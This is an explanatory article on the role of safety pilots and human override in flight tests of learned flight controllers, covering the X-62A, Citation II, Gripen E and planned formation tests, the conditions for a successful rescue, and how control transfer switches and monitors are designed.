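# Safety pilots and human override in flight tests of aircraft flown by learned controllers

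## Learned flight controllers and why a human stands ready in their tests

A learned flight controller is software that flies an aircraft, or handles part of the flying, and gets at least some of its behaviour from training or from learning in the air rather than from code an engineer wrote by hand. Many are neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn measurements such as airspeed and bank angle into commands. From 2006 to 2008 NASA and Boeing flew a modified F-15B fighter with a neural network that kept adjusting itself in flight. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) recount the programme's history in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*. In December 2022 air-combat software from four teams flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16.

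In flight tests of learned controllers, a safety pilot on board, or a remote pilot on the ground if the aircraft is uncrewed, usually stands ready to take over. This lets engineers fly software they cannot yet vouch for. How much protection the pilot provides depends on how the controller fails and how much opportunity the test leaves to correct the failure.

In 1912, the Sperry autopilot already controlled the elevator and rudder using measurements of heading and attitude (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*). A proportional-integral-derivative controller, a common classical type, adds three terms based on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer can work out what it will do from its three gains, but nobody can do the same for a network with millions of weights.

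### Two kinds of learned controller

The air-combat software on the X-62A consisted of agents, that is, learned controllers that choose manoeuvres. Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce one. The designers write a reward function, which gives points for good outcomes and deducts them for bad ones, and leave the software to find the actions that collect the most. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe the loop. At each time step the software reads the state of a simulated aircraft, issues a command, and receives the next state and a reward. A training algorithm then shifts the weights towards commands that earned more. Thousands to millions of such interactions produce a policy π, a mapping from what the software observes to what it commands, which aims to maximise the expected value of

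r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers thus specify what counts as success and leave the conduct to the training. In situations that the training never visited, the network still issues a command, and nothing in the procedure vouches for it.

Search, an Air Force test pilot, reports that the agents in the X-62A programme had control of the stick, rudder and throttle. An F-16 airframe does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so a conventional flight control system moves the control surfaces in response to the stick. Moving the stick fore and aft commands load factor (how many times the aircraft's weight the wings carry), and moving it sideways commands roll rate. The agent in effect commands these two quantities and the throttle, and proven software does the rest.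 The agent's errors are therefore likely to be errors of manoeuvre, such as a well-flown turn in the wrong direction.

Engineers freeze the weights of such an agent before flight, but they may change them again soon afterward. Shield AI, one of the companies behind the X-62A agents, said in an interview for The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that the teams refined up to 8 million network parameters per agent in one four-week test window. A safety pilot's experience with one version may therefore not carry over to the next.

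The other kind of controller keeps learning in the air. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, flew one on a Cessna Citation II business jet in November 2022 and August 2023. It began every trial with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training. For the first 20 seconds or so it moved a control surface in a fixed pattern and watched the response, from which it estimated, 1,000 times a second, the two matrices F and G in

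Δx(t+1) ≈ F·Δx(t) + G·Δδ(t)

Here Δx is the change in the aircraft's motion, Δδ is the change in the position of the control surfaces, and G describes which way and how strongly the aircraft responds when the elevator or aileron moves. The controller then estimated the future cost of its tracking errors and chose the surface movement that minimized it. It sent its commands directly to the surfaces, with no conventional control system in between, and a mistake could push the aircraft in the wrong direction. A high learning rate adds another danger because, as Emami and colleagues point out, it can drive the actuators to their limits and excite motions that the design model leaves out.

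### How a flight test is organised

Test teams divide their work into test points, which are single planned manoeuvres or conditions with set starting values and set reasons to stop. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights of the X-62A. To test whether protective software would hold limits on load factor, altitude and position, a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break those limits.

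Hobbs and colleagues set out a fuller plan for a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a neural network steers a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Human pilots take off and fly to the test range. Engineers in a control room on the ground follow the flight, select each test point and decide when to end it. Someone on board switches the network on for that point and off afterwards. Nearby traffic is a reason for the safety pilot to take control, and any unforeseen condition ends the test.

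The plan also limits how much of the aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes in which it may fly, a test can use. The X-62A's simulation system confines an experiment to a smaller envelope inside that of the F-16, and it disconnects the experimental controller when a value such as angle of attack or airspeed leaves the smaller envelope. The margin between the two envelopes gives the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft. The plan also sets abort limits, such as a minimum altitude, at which someone must end the test point.

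Learning in flight makes these limits harder to choose. Konatala and colleagues set the dimensions of the airspace with their pilots and the boundaries of the envelope with technicians. These limits capped the length of a trial, but the algorithm needed a minimum number of samples before its estimates settled. The two requirements conflicted in roll, because the Citation slowly drifts away from wings-level flight when nobody corrects it, and a long learning phase left the controller with a large error to remove. When the team shortened the phases, they fixed the controller's parameters before these had converged, and the aircraft again drifted away from level.

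Test teams move from mild conditions to demanding ones, a practice known as build-up. An agent first runs in a simulator, then on the real flight hardware on the ground, then in the air. In Have Leash, the lead aircraft is first a computer simulation, then a piloted simulator, and finally a real aircraft, which removes the risk of collision from the early flights. The Citation team first flew the estimation step alone, then added the training step, and finally let the controller steer. NASA and Boeing carried out their build-up over years. In the 2003 flights, the F-15B's networks updated a model of the aircraft, but the flight controls did not make full use of it.

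Reviewers also rate the risk of a test before it flies. They list the hazards and judge how severe and how likely each is with the precautions in place. A higher rating generally sends the decision to a more senior official. For Have Leash, the hazards include loss of control, too little separation, and a manoeuvre violent enough to injure the safety pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that high risk and the lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of such systems. The X-62A has safety pilots who can disengage the software independently, so their presence is part of the case for allowing the flight.

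### What simulation and proof leave open

A safety pilot is needed because testing on the ground cannot practically establish that a controller is safe. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take hundreds of billions of hours. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than eleven thousand years to complete the first hundred billion. The estimate is for assuring safety in general, and a short supervised test requires far less assurance, but it shows that exhaustive testing is impractical.

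Formal verification replaces trials with proof, but the proof applies only if its assumptions hold. The protective software of Singletary and colleagues comes with a theorem that, from any state in which a backup manoeuvre can bring the aircraft to a safe condition without breaking a limit, some control exists that keeps it within limits from then on. The theorem assumes that the backup manoeuvre works and that the aircraft follows the equation of motion ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Engineers must measure whether a particular jet follows the equation closely enough on a given day. Emami and colleagues observe that researchers have often been unable to establish a solid mathematical basis for the stability of controllers that consist of a single network and use no model of the aircraft.

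Simulations leave things out, sometimes things as ordinary as sensor delay. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) presents a controller for a high-fidelity Citation model built from flight data of the same research aircraft that Konatala and colleagues later used. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and simplified actuators. On the real aircraft, Konatala and colleagues reported sensor delays of about 15 milliseconds for rotation rates, 90 for pitch and bank angles, and 300 for airspeed and altitude. A controller running at 100 steps a second, as the simulated one did, would issue about thirty commands before receiving the airspeed measured at the time of the first.

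The Citation flights show the effect of such a gap. The team had tuned its controller against worst-case models and checked its sensitivity to sensor noise, bias and delay, but lacked accurate models of the aircraft's own sensors. In two of the first four trials, the estimates in G had the wrong sign. The controller was then using a model in which the elevator acted backwards, so it at first commanded pitch in the wrong direction, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft out of normal flight. The team marked five of the 21 trials in the two campaigns as unsuccessful. All five were among the first ten, in which the controller learned for a while and then fixed its parameters. The eleven later trials used continuous learning, and all met the team's criteria. Continuous learning may explain the improvement, since it can correct a bad estimate, but the team had also gained experience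 by then, and the order of the trials does not separate the two explanations.

An agent with frozen weights may also face situations that its training never included. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that had learned to fly an aircraft into a target. In simulation, each episode ended at the interception. In real flight, the aircraft kept going with the target now behind it, and in three of six engagements with a stationary virtual target it made an aggressive manoeuvre to get the target back into view. In earlier flights, telemetry had also arrived more slowly than in training, at 10 to 20 times a second instead of 40 to 50. The policy did intercept its target, and its flight otherwise resembled the simulation. Such a policy may surprise a safety pilot just after it has completed its task.

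Large aircraft show the gap too, though public accounts give less detail. In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the manager of the X-62A combat programme reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without naming them. On the F-15B, the learning network improved pitch performance when the tests imitated structural damage. When they imitated faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight gain in pitch to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses feed each other. Later refinements improved the results considerably. The oscillations arose between the pilot and the controller, so a human who takes hold of a misbehaving aircraft can add to the problem.

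### Five conditions for a rescue

Suppose that a learned controller fails in a way that will probably end in harm unless a human intervenes. For the human to prevent it, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
2. The decision to take over comes in time.
3. Control actually transfers from the software to the human.
4. Enough recovery margin (height, distance or load) remains at that moment.
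5. The pilot recovers the aircraft.

Write N, D, T, M and R for these events. The chance of a rescue is then

P(rescue) = P(N) × P(D | N) × P(T | N, D) × P(M | N, D, T) × P(R | N, D, T, M)

where the bar means "given that". The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require the steps to be independent. Some invented numbers show how it behaves. With a chance of 0.95 at every step, the product is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so a human who looks dependable at each stage still fails to prevent more than one accident in five. To reach 0.95 overall, each step would need about 0.99. If four steps stay at 0.95 and one falls to 0.5, the chance of rescue drops to about 0.41, and no amount of polish on the other four can lift it above 0.5.

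The conditions after the bars mean that rates from separate experiments can be multiplied only if each experiment starts where the previous step would have left the pilot. A rested pilot in a simulator may recover from a steep dive nearly every time, but the last factor is how often a pilot recovers after a late discovery and a hurried takeover, with the height that is left. A single cause can also impair several steps at once. Hobbs and colleagues list cases where the autonomous behaviour distracts the pilot, or where the pilot is overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high load. A sudden hard pull by the controller might delay recognition and decision, use up margin, and leave the pilot in poor condition to fly.

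The chance of harm also depends on f, the chance of such a failure in one test point. It equals f × (1 − P(rescue)). Ground testing and build-up mainly reduce f. A restricted envelope mainly helps meet the fourth condition, because it ends the test while there is still room for a rescue.

The Have Leash plan takes the first condition almost for granted, since it assumes that the pilots or the ground crew will detect any departure from foreseeable conditions. This is reasonable enough for weather or approaching traffic, but a network that flies smoothly towards the wrong place gives them far fewer signs that something is wrong.

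## Who the safety pilot is and where they sit

The safety pilot is the pilot on board who monitors the controller under test and takes control when needed. On a given flight, this is whoever has the aircraft once the controller stops flying it, regardless of rank or seat. On the X-62A, and on a modified Learjet that the company Calspan operates for the same kind of experiment, an automatic monitor can disconnect the controller and give control to the safety pilot, who may therefore have to take over at a moment they did not choose.

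In Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues' hypothetical formation test, the wingman aircraft carries at least two people. A test pilot or engineer operates the network, and the safety pilot flies whenever the network is off. While the network is flying, the safety pilot does almost nothing but watch.

The monitor guards the flight envelope, and a safety filter alters commands that would bring the wingman too close to the lead aircraft or take it off the range. The safety pilot backs up the filter and watches for breaches of several desirable conditions that neither system enforces. When the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Between 300 and 100 feet, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet a second, so the pilot has at least 20 seconds to watch it cover that distance. It should also keep 50 feet clear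 of the path the lead flew in the last minute, because the lead's jet wash can upset a following aircraft.

A short breach of these conditions may be harmless. Some aircraft can cross the jet wash quickly without trouble, but staying in it can lead to loss of control. Losing sight of the lead aircraft for a few seconds can also be safe in some circumstances. Someone has to judge how long is too long while an agent flies in unfamiliar ways, and that judgement would be hard to reduce to a fixed limit.

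Some tests depend more on the safety pilot than others. Have Raider, an earlier formation test, flew a conventional controller on the aircraft that is now the X-62A. An automatic collision avoidance system was on board, but it only recorded when it would have acted, so the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. In Have Leash, the safety pilot was what Hobbs and colleagues call "the last line of safety", behind the filter and the envelope monitor. A lapse in the safety pilot's attention could therefore have led to a collision in Have Raider that might have been avoided in Have Leash.

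### The people around the safety pilot

The pilot in command has final responsibility for the flight from before take-off until after landing, including deciding whether to take off and when to turn back. A safety pilot may also be the pilot in command, but guarding against the controller's mistakes is a separate job that matters only while the controller is on.

An evaluation pilot judges the system under test, often by flying it or setting it tasks. One example is the pilot who deliberately tried to push the X-62A past its limits in the tests of protective software described earlier. Evaluation pilots want to see what a system does close to its limits, and a safety pilot has to decide when it has come too close. If the two disagree on a two-seat aircraft, the safety pilot can end the test point.

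The test engineer on board operates the experimental system and need not be able to fly. A test conductor runs the test from the control room, but someone in the aircraft has to carry out any decision to stop. A chase pilot flies a separate aircraft nearby and can see smoke, a loose panel or approaching traffic. The Have Leash plan includes a chase aircraft for photography that follows at a safe distance. Conductors and chase pilots can help with the first two conditions for a rescue, noticing the failure and deciding in time. They usually cannot control the test aircraft, so the remaining conditions depend on the people inside it.

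In US civil aviation, a "safety pilot" has a different job. Pilots practising instrument flight in clear weather wear a hood or similar device that blocks their view outside, so a second pilot watches for other traffic. AVweb's *Safety Pilot Rules* describes this person as the eyes of the pilot under the hood.

The legal requirements stand in the federal code, under the eCFR's *§ 91.109 Flight instruction; Simulated instrument flight and certain flight tests*. The safety pilot must occupy the other control seat and normally needs at least a private pilot certificate with ratings for that category and class of aircraft. The pilot must see adequately ahead and to each side, or have a competent observer on board to make up for a poor view. The aircraft must have working dual controls, with an exception for some single-engine aeroplanes whose one control wheel swings across from seat to seat.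 (The "flight tests" in the section's title are examinations of pilots, not trials of aircraft.)

Civil rules also treat keeping lookout and being in command as separate roles. According to Flying's *Safety Pilot Rules*, the safety pilot may be the pilot in command or only a required crew member, and the qualifications needed depend on the role. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has issued a legal interpretation of a case in which the hooded pilot was in command and the safety pilot was second in command.

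Civil safety pilots and safety pilots in tests of learned controllers both sit at working controls while somebody or something else flies. The civil safety pilot guards against traffic that the qualified human flying the aircraft cannot see, but in a test of a learned controller, the danger may come from the controller itself. A private certificate can be enough for the civil job, but it does not show whether its holder could recognise a misbehaving agent in a fighter or recover from what it had done.

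### Front seat, back seat, left seat

The X-62A has two seats, one behind the other. Hobbs and colleagues put the safety pilot in front and the test engineer behind. But in May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in front with the safety pilot behind him. According to the U.S. Air Force, agents flew a series of test points against a simulated threat, and neither man touched the controls. The Air Force dates the flight to 2 May, while FlightGlobal gives 3 May.

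Both arrangements can be right, because the best seat may depend on the test. In formation, the safety pilot has to see the lead aircraft. Under the Have Leash plan, the wingman stays level with the lead or below it once they are within 500 feet, so that the safety pilot can keep the lead in sight. The view ahead is open from the front seat, but a pilot in the back has to look past a seat and its occupant. On Kendall's flight the threat was simulated, so there was no real aircraft close ahead to hit, and the poorer view from the back mattered less. This explanation is an inference, since neither Hobbs and colleagues nor the Air Force gives a reason for the seating. The evidence is also uneven, because Kendall's flight took place, while Have Leash was a plan for a test that might use either the X-62A or the Learjet.

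The front and back seats seem to differ less in access to the controls than in view. The Air Force said that neither man touched the controls, which implies that each had some within reach. A safety pilot in the back could therefore take over, but might see a converging aircraft later than a safety pilot in front would. The civil rule addresses a similar problem by allowing a competent observer to supplement the safety pilot's view. A test pilot in the front seat could do that for a safety pilot in the back, but a visiting official could not be expected to. On Kendall's flight, the safety pilot was therefore probably the only person on board prepared to deal with a failure.

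Accounts of the X-62A's earlier mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 differ on how many safety pilots there were. FlightGlobal, citing DARPA, reports two safety pilots who never had to intervene. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) mentions one pilot in the cockpit as a failsafe. If both safety pilots were in the X-62A, one had the forward view and the other could take over if the first was incapacitated. Having two aboard would make sense in a dogfight, where a real aircraft is close and the manoeuvres are hard.

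In Calspan's Learjet, the pilots sit side by side, usually with the safety pilot on the left. Hobbs and colleagues point out that what the safety pilot can see therefore depends on the manoeuvre and on which side of the lead the wingman joins. If the wingman joins on the lead's right, the safety pilot can see the lead through their own window. If it joins on the left, they must look across the cockpit, past the other pilot. Banking away from the lead can hide it completely, because the wingman's belly then faces the lead. The position that planners choose for an agent to fly to thus affects how well the safety pilot can watch it get there.

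One advantage of side-by-side seating is that each person can see the other's hands, the displays and the switches. In the X-62A, the front pilot has to turn round to see what the person behind is doing, so the two depend more on speech.

### A crew on board an aircraft meant to fly empty

Pipistrel, a maker of light aircraft, tested the flight control system for an uncrewed aircraft on an optionally piloted one, which can fly with or without a pilot. Two engineers described the work in a talk that the Flight Test Safety Committee has published. The team started with a two-seater model that had a 100-horsepower engine and hundreds of aircraft already flying. They fitted a flight control system from a Munich company alongside the existing mechanical controls. Engineers designed and tuned the system's control laws by conventional means, so the case is relevant to how to arrange a crew but not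 to how learned controllers fail.

The safety pilot sat on the left, where the standard cockpit remained, and flew to the test area, watched for traffic and handled the functions that the team had not automated, including some of the engine controls. On the right, the team replaced the usual equipment with a fly-by-wire stick, which sends its commands through the computers, and a tablet for running the tests. An engineer in that seat could start automatic manoeuvres, change their settings or fly the aircraft through the system under test. The safety pilot could disconnect the system and fly the plane as an ordinary light aircraft using the standard controls.

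Others on the ground received live data, heard everything the crew said over an open microphone, and could call the aircraft if they noticed something. They normally only monitored, but on one flight a ground station in Munich commanded an automatic take-off, a circuit and a landing. The aircraft did not depend on that station because a pilot was in the cockpit, so the team could test the station and the data link without a failure of either adding much danger.

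Putting a crew on board exposes two people to harm in a test meant to reduce the risk of an uncrewed aircraft. The engineers acknowledged this but argued that the benefits justified it. The pilot could begin each test at a safe height and in a known condition, the crew could see at once what had gone well or badly, and a permit to fly was easier to get. The engineers also had to build a second aircraft for the crew. Its weight and balance differed somewhat from those of the uncrewed one, and its systems lacked the same redundancy. A good result with a crew on board therefore left some questions about the uncrewed aircraft unanswered.

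The team also considered flying with a test pilot alone but decided that adding a system expert was safer, because the system was complex and one person would have had too much to monitor. Having two people matters most near the ground, since the main hazard in the automatic landing tests was loss of control just above the runway. Even with precautions, the team rated the remaining risk as medium. The arrangement was workable, as the aircraft had made 65 automatic landings by the time of the talk. But the team did not run comparable tests with one pilot, so their view that two people were safer rests on judgement.

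### The Gripen E, with one seat

The Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, has a single seat, so one person does every job on board. In 2025 its manufacturer, Saab, flew it with Centaur, a reinforcement-learning agent from the defence company Helsing. Helsing (2025) reports flights over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June, and Saab says there were three flights in all. The flights tested combat beyond visual range, in which pilots use sensors and missiles to fight opponents they cannot see.

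After the pilot switched Centaur on, the agent controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire simulated missiles. On the third flight, the opponent was a real, crewed Gripen D. Saab (2025) says the team varied the starting distances and speeds, and cut off data from the command system to test how robust the agent was. According to The War Zone, an airborne early warning aircraft supplied both fighters with target data.

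Helsing says that a safety pilot could take back control at all times. The cockpit has one seat, so the safety pilot must have been the person who switched the agent on. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, was one of the pilots. The pilot on such a flight meets the definition of a safety pilot because they are on board, monitor the agent and can take control. But they are also pilot in command, operate the experimental system, evaluate it and decide whether to act on its cues to fire.

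Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* differs, reporting that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. A pilot flying those commands by hand would have had no control to take back and could have rejected a command by not following it. Helsing, however, states that the aircraft gave control to Centaur, and Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*, drawing on Saab's statement, also describes control passing to the agent. This version is better supported because, although both companies have an interest in presenting their agent as autonomous, they have first-hand knowledge of the flights. The simulator in Shephard Media's account may have been a simulated opponent, since Saab stresses that the Gripen D on the third flight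 was real.

When one person holds all the roles, the first problem is limited attention. Pipistrel's team thought that one pilot would have too much to monitor in a light aircraft, and a fighter pilot in a simulated missile fight also has to think about tactics. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, told reporters that an agent of this kind gives the pilot "a lot of free brain power" for other things. That is a reason to have the agent in service, but during a test, a pilot who uses the spare capacity for tactics is not using it to watch the agent.

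The aircraft also loses a second chance to notice a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one watcher misses a failure 20 per cent of the time. Two watchers whose misses were independent would both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But some causes affect everybody on board, such as a violent pull, or a wrong manoeuvre that looks right to both. If such a cause makes both miss 10 per cent of failures, and each still misses 20 per cent overall, the chance that both miss is

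0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

where 1/9 is each watcher's chance of a miss when the shared cause is absent. The second person still nearly halves the misses, but helps much less than independence would suggest. A colleague on the ground would escape the violent pull, though not necessarily the mistaken belief that all was well.

Merging the roles of evaluator and safety pilot also removes a possible disagreement about when to stop. An evaluator has a reason to let a strange manoeuvre continue, since it may be the most informative moment of the flight. A separate safety pilot, who is not there to collect data, can end it more freely than a lone pilot, who has to weigh the data against the danger, perhaps in a few seconds. Abort limits written before the flight help because the pilot has already made part of the decision.

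Having only one pilot also has advantages. There is no confusion between two people over who is flying, and the pilot loses no time telling a colleague to take over. A collision with the opponent is also less of a danger in combat beyond visual range than in a dogfight or a formation test, because the aircraft are farther apart. The Gripen E's design may help too. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that the aircraft keeps mission software separate from flight-critical functions. This separation makes a fault in an agent less likely to stop the pilot from flying the aircraft. The pilot still has to notice bad manoeuvres by the agent, which the separation alone does not prevent.

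AIN reports that by November 2026 Saab had been testing its own agents on a Gripen E for about two years, on tasks such as denying an area to an enemy and assessing battle damage. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that one agent controlled the aircraft autonomously in simulated combat. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said that the agents were ready for operational use but were waiting on the Swedish procurement agency and air force, which he thought might need only months, or at most some years.

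Saab considers it a selling point that none of this required a special experimental aircraft such as the X-62A. A test in the standard fighter also shows how a lone pilot manages an agent in the cockpit where the pilot would later use it. This is a fair reason to fly such tests eventually, but a weaker reason to start with them, when the agent's behavior is least familiar. Saab also has a two-seat version, the Gripen F, in which a separate safety pilot could monitor a new agent before it flies with a lone pilot.

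## Authority to take control and how control changes hands

Even a well-positioned safety pilot needs permission to take control from the learned controller, a physical means of doing so, and a duty to do so at stated limits. A test can provide some of these without the others. For example, a test conductor has permission to stop the test but no means of taking control, and a pilot with a working switch may have no agreed limit at which to use it.

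In Hobbs and colleagues' plan for Have Leash, the hypothetical formation test, the ground station, the lead aircraft and the wingman can each stop the test at any time if the flight is in danger, and the wingman's safety pilot has the final say. The safety pilot should have the lead in sight throughout, whereas the lead pilot may lose sight of the wingman. The sensible reading of "final say" is that the safety pilot can refuse to continue a test point but cannot overrule anyone else's decision to stop one.

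On the X-62A, the safety pilot already had this authority before learned agents flew the aircraft. FlightGlobal described the aircraft when test pilots used it mainly to simulate other aircraft in flight. The safety pilot sat in the rear cockpit, managed the experimental system's settings and kept all the functions of a pilot in command, and so could take over without asking.

### One test point on the X-62A

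In autumn 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flight-tested agents that tried to evade missiles generated by a simulation connected to the aircraft. The project, Have Remy, was a collaboration with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's research arm. Participants told Aerospace America about roughly half a dozen flights with at least five agents.

Each flight began with a manual take-off by a crew of two. On one flight, James Wang, a flight test engineer, sat in front and the pilot sat behind. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) had already described the rear seat as the safety pilot's, so the aircraft's original layout may explain the seating on such flights better than the view does.

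The students had loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the aircraft. Once airborne, the crew picked a scenario and an agent. Have Leash has a similar stage, where Hobbs and colleagues add checks before anyone switches the network on. The interface has to confirm that the wingman is far enough from the edge of the range and from the lead for the safety filter to prevent a violation. The crew should change the boundaries of the range only while the safety pilot is flying. Without such checks, an agent could start from a position where a violation is already unavoidable, and the safety pilot would have to handle an emergency within seconds of the network being switched on.

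The crew then pressed "go" to give the agent control of the jet. Bailey and Landers describe an earlier form of the aircraft, in which a second flight control system ran in parallel with the normal F-16 control laws. Once the crew engaged it in the air, it commanded the tail, ailerons, rudder, flaps and thrust with almost full authority. The computers have changed since, but Hobbs and colleagues describe the same basic arrangement, with an experimental system that someone engages on an otherwise normal aircraft.

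The crew watched while the agent flew. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the agents mostly did what he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but sometimes did things he did not recognise as missile evasion. Wang remembered an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive. The manoeuvre makes aerodynamic sense because pushing reverses the wing's lift, so an aircraft banked right turns left. But for the first second or so, it would have looked much like a turn to the right.

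Each run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the agent exceeded the safety parameters. The crew then took the controls and either landed or set up the next run. Wu did not specify whether a person or an automatic safety trip ended the runs that exceeded a limit. Either could have, since the X-62A has both.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points. Over six flights, that is about 17 per flight. Control changed hands twice in each test point, so crews averaged more than thirty changes of control per flight and got plenty of practice at routine ones. Most of the pilots' takeovers probably came at the planned end of a run, when the pilot was expecting them. Lockheed Martin does not report how many followed a breach of the safety parameters, so the tests are better evidence that control can be transferred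 routinely than that a pilot can take over in an emergency.

When the missile warning came, the pilot did not have to fly the evasion but did have to decide throughout whether to let it continue. OJ Sanchez, who runs Skunk Works, told reporters that the pilot "didn't have to do anything", according to Defense One (2026), which is true only of the evasion itself. Lockheed Martin claims the project proved that such agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time". The flights support "controlled" fairly well, but "understood" is harder to accept because a fighter pilot on the project could not always recognise what the agent was doing.

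### What the switch depends on

In Have Leash, the safety pilot's stick sends commands all the time, even while the network is flying. The control selector passes either the pilot's commands or the network's to the aircraft. To take over, the pilot sends a request to the envelope monitor, which switches the selector to the pilot's commands. In a safety trip, the monitor makes the same switch without a request.

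The pilot's request to take control bypasses both the network and the safety filter. If the request had to pass through the network, a frozen network would block the takeover, and a network that had learned some strange behavior might block it too.

Keeping the takeover independent of the agent also saves a lot of verification work. According to Bailey and Landers, crews can fly experimental software without extensive verification because the safety pilot can take over at any time. This matters more for learned controllers than it did for the software of 1998. During Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's engineers changed the agents and sent updates to the aircraft within hours. If the takeover ran through the agent, every update would require new evidence that the takeover still worked.

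The pilot still depends on a computer to take control, and a fault in the envelope monitor could block the pilot's request. Hobbs and colleagues therefore want both the monitor and the selector to default to the safety pilot when they fail, and they want the pilot's commands to reach the selector by two to four redundant paths. The selector should also give the pilot control if the filter stops sending commands.

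If the network stops sending commands, control does not change hands. The filter keeps following the last command it received or, if there was none, continues the manoeuvre already under way. The aircraft could therefore keep turning after the network that ordered the turn had stopped working. This is a reasonable way to handle a short dropout, and the filter would still guard against a collision. But the pilot might not be able to tell a failed network from one sending steady commands, and so relies on the fault message that the plan also requires.

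The network, the filter and the monitor also get their speed, position and attitude data from the same sensors, so one bad measurement can cause errors in all three. The people on board can also see out through the canopy, and Hobbs and colleagues expect the safety pilot to check the instruments against that view.

Test aircraft give the pilot several physical ways to take control. A button or paddle is quick and leaves little doubt about the pilot's intent, provided the pilot can reach it. At a load factor of 6, a 4-kilogram arm feels like 24 kilograms, which is a good reason to put the switch on the stick. A force override disengages the controller when the pilot pushes or pulls the stick harder than a set threshold. This suits a startled pilot who grabs the stick, but a jolt can end the test by accident if the threshold is low, and a high threshold means the pilot has to push or pull hard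 against the controller before it disengages.

A mechanical override connects the safety pilot's controls directly to the control surfaces, so no software has to pass on the commands. In Calspan's Learjet, only the right-hand controls go through the computers. The safety pilot's controls on the left stay connected to the surfaces, according to View from the Cockpit (2009), a pilot's personal account of flying the aircraft. The experimental actuators must still release the surfaces or be weak enough for the safety pilot to overpower.

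On an uncrewed aircraft, the pilot may override the controller by switching modes. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes NASA's E1, a vehicle whose software modelled its behaviour during flight. The remote pilot had no control in full autonomy mode, but could intervene at any time by switching to safety mode, in which the stick moved the control surfaces directly.

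### Jolts, and doubt about who is flying

Suppose that the switch works. At that instant the aircraft stops obeying one set of commands and starts obeying another, and the two may be far apart. Singletary and colleagues model the load factor N of the X-62A as following the commanded value with a short lag. By the same model, a switch from the agent's command Nₐ to the pilot's command Nₚ gives

N(t) = Nₚ + (Nₐ − Nₚ)·e^(−t/τ)

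where t is the time since the switch and τ is the lag. Take an agent that is holding a 4 g turn while the safety pilot's stick rests at 1 g, with an invented lag of half a second. The load falls to about 2.1 g after half a second and 1.4 g after a full one. The crew feel a lurch, and the aircraft comes out of its turn although nobody decided that it should. Had the agent been pushing at −1 g, as in a manoeuvre like the one Wang described, the same resting stick would have slammed the crew back into their seats.

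The Learjet largely avoids this problem because the safety pilot's controls move with the surfaces while the computers fly, so they are already in the right position when the pilot takes over. Their movement also lets the pilot feel what the controller is doing. FlightGlobal lists automatic throttle tracking among the equipment in the X-62A's rear cockpit. It probably serves a similar purpose, because a throttle lever in the wrong position would change the thrust abruptly when control changed hands.

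A takeover can also change how the aircraft handles. When the X-62A imitates another aircraft, the pilot in front feels the imitated handling, and a takeover brings back that of the ordinary F-16. This is an argument for a separate safety pilot, who knows the F-16 and has not just been adapting to a different aircraft. The E1's engineers sometimes made it artificially unstable in its two test modes by feeding signals to spare control surfaces, so a return to safety mode presumably made the aircraft easier to fly just as the pilot took over. Even an improvement can surprise a pilot who has been correcting for the old behaviour.

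A gradual transfer would soften all these jolts. Singletary and colleagues blended the pilot's commands with protective ones partly so that the pilot would feel no abrupt change. Blending has a serious drawback when the pilot is taking over from a failing controller, because in a one-second transfer that controller still supplies half of the command after half a second. It seems better to line up the controls beforehand and then switch completely.

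When two human pilots exchange control, one can announce that they have it and the other can confirm. An agent cannot give that confirmation, so the safety pilot depends on a status display. Hobbs and colleagues consider two ways the display could be wrong. If it shows the network flying after the monitor has handed control to the pilot, nobody flies the aircraft, and it may begin to go out of control. If it shows the pilot in control while the network is still flying, the pilot finds that the aircraft does not respond and may be alarmed enough to call off the flight.

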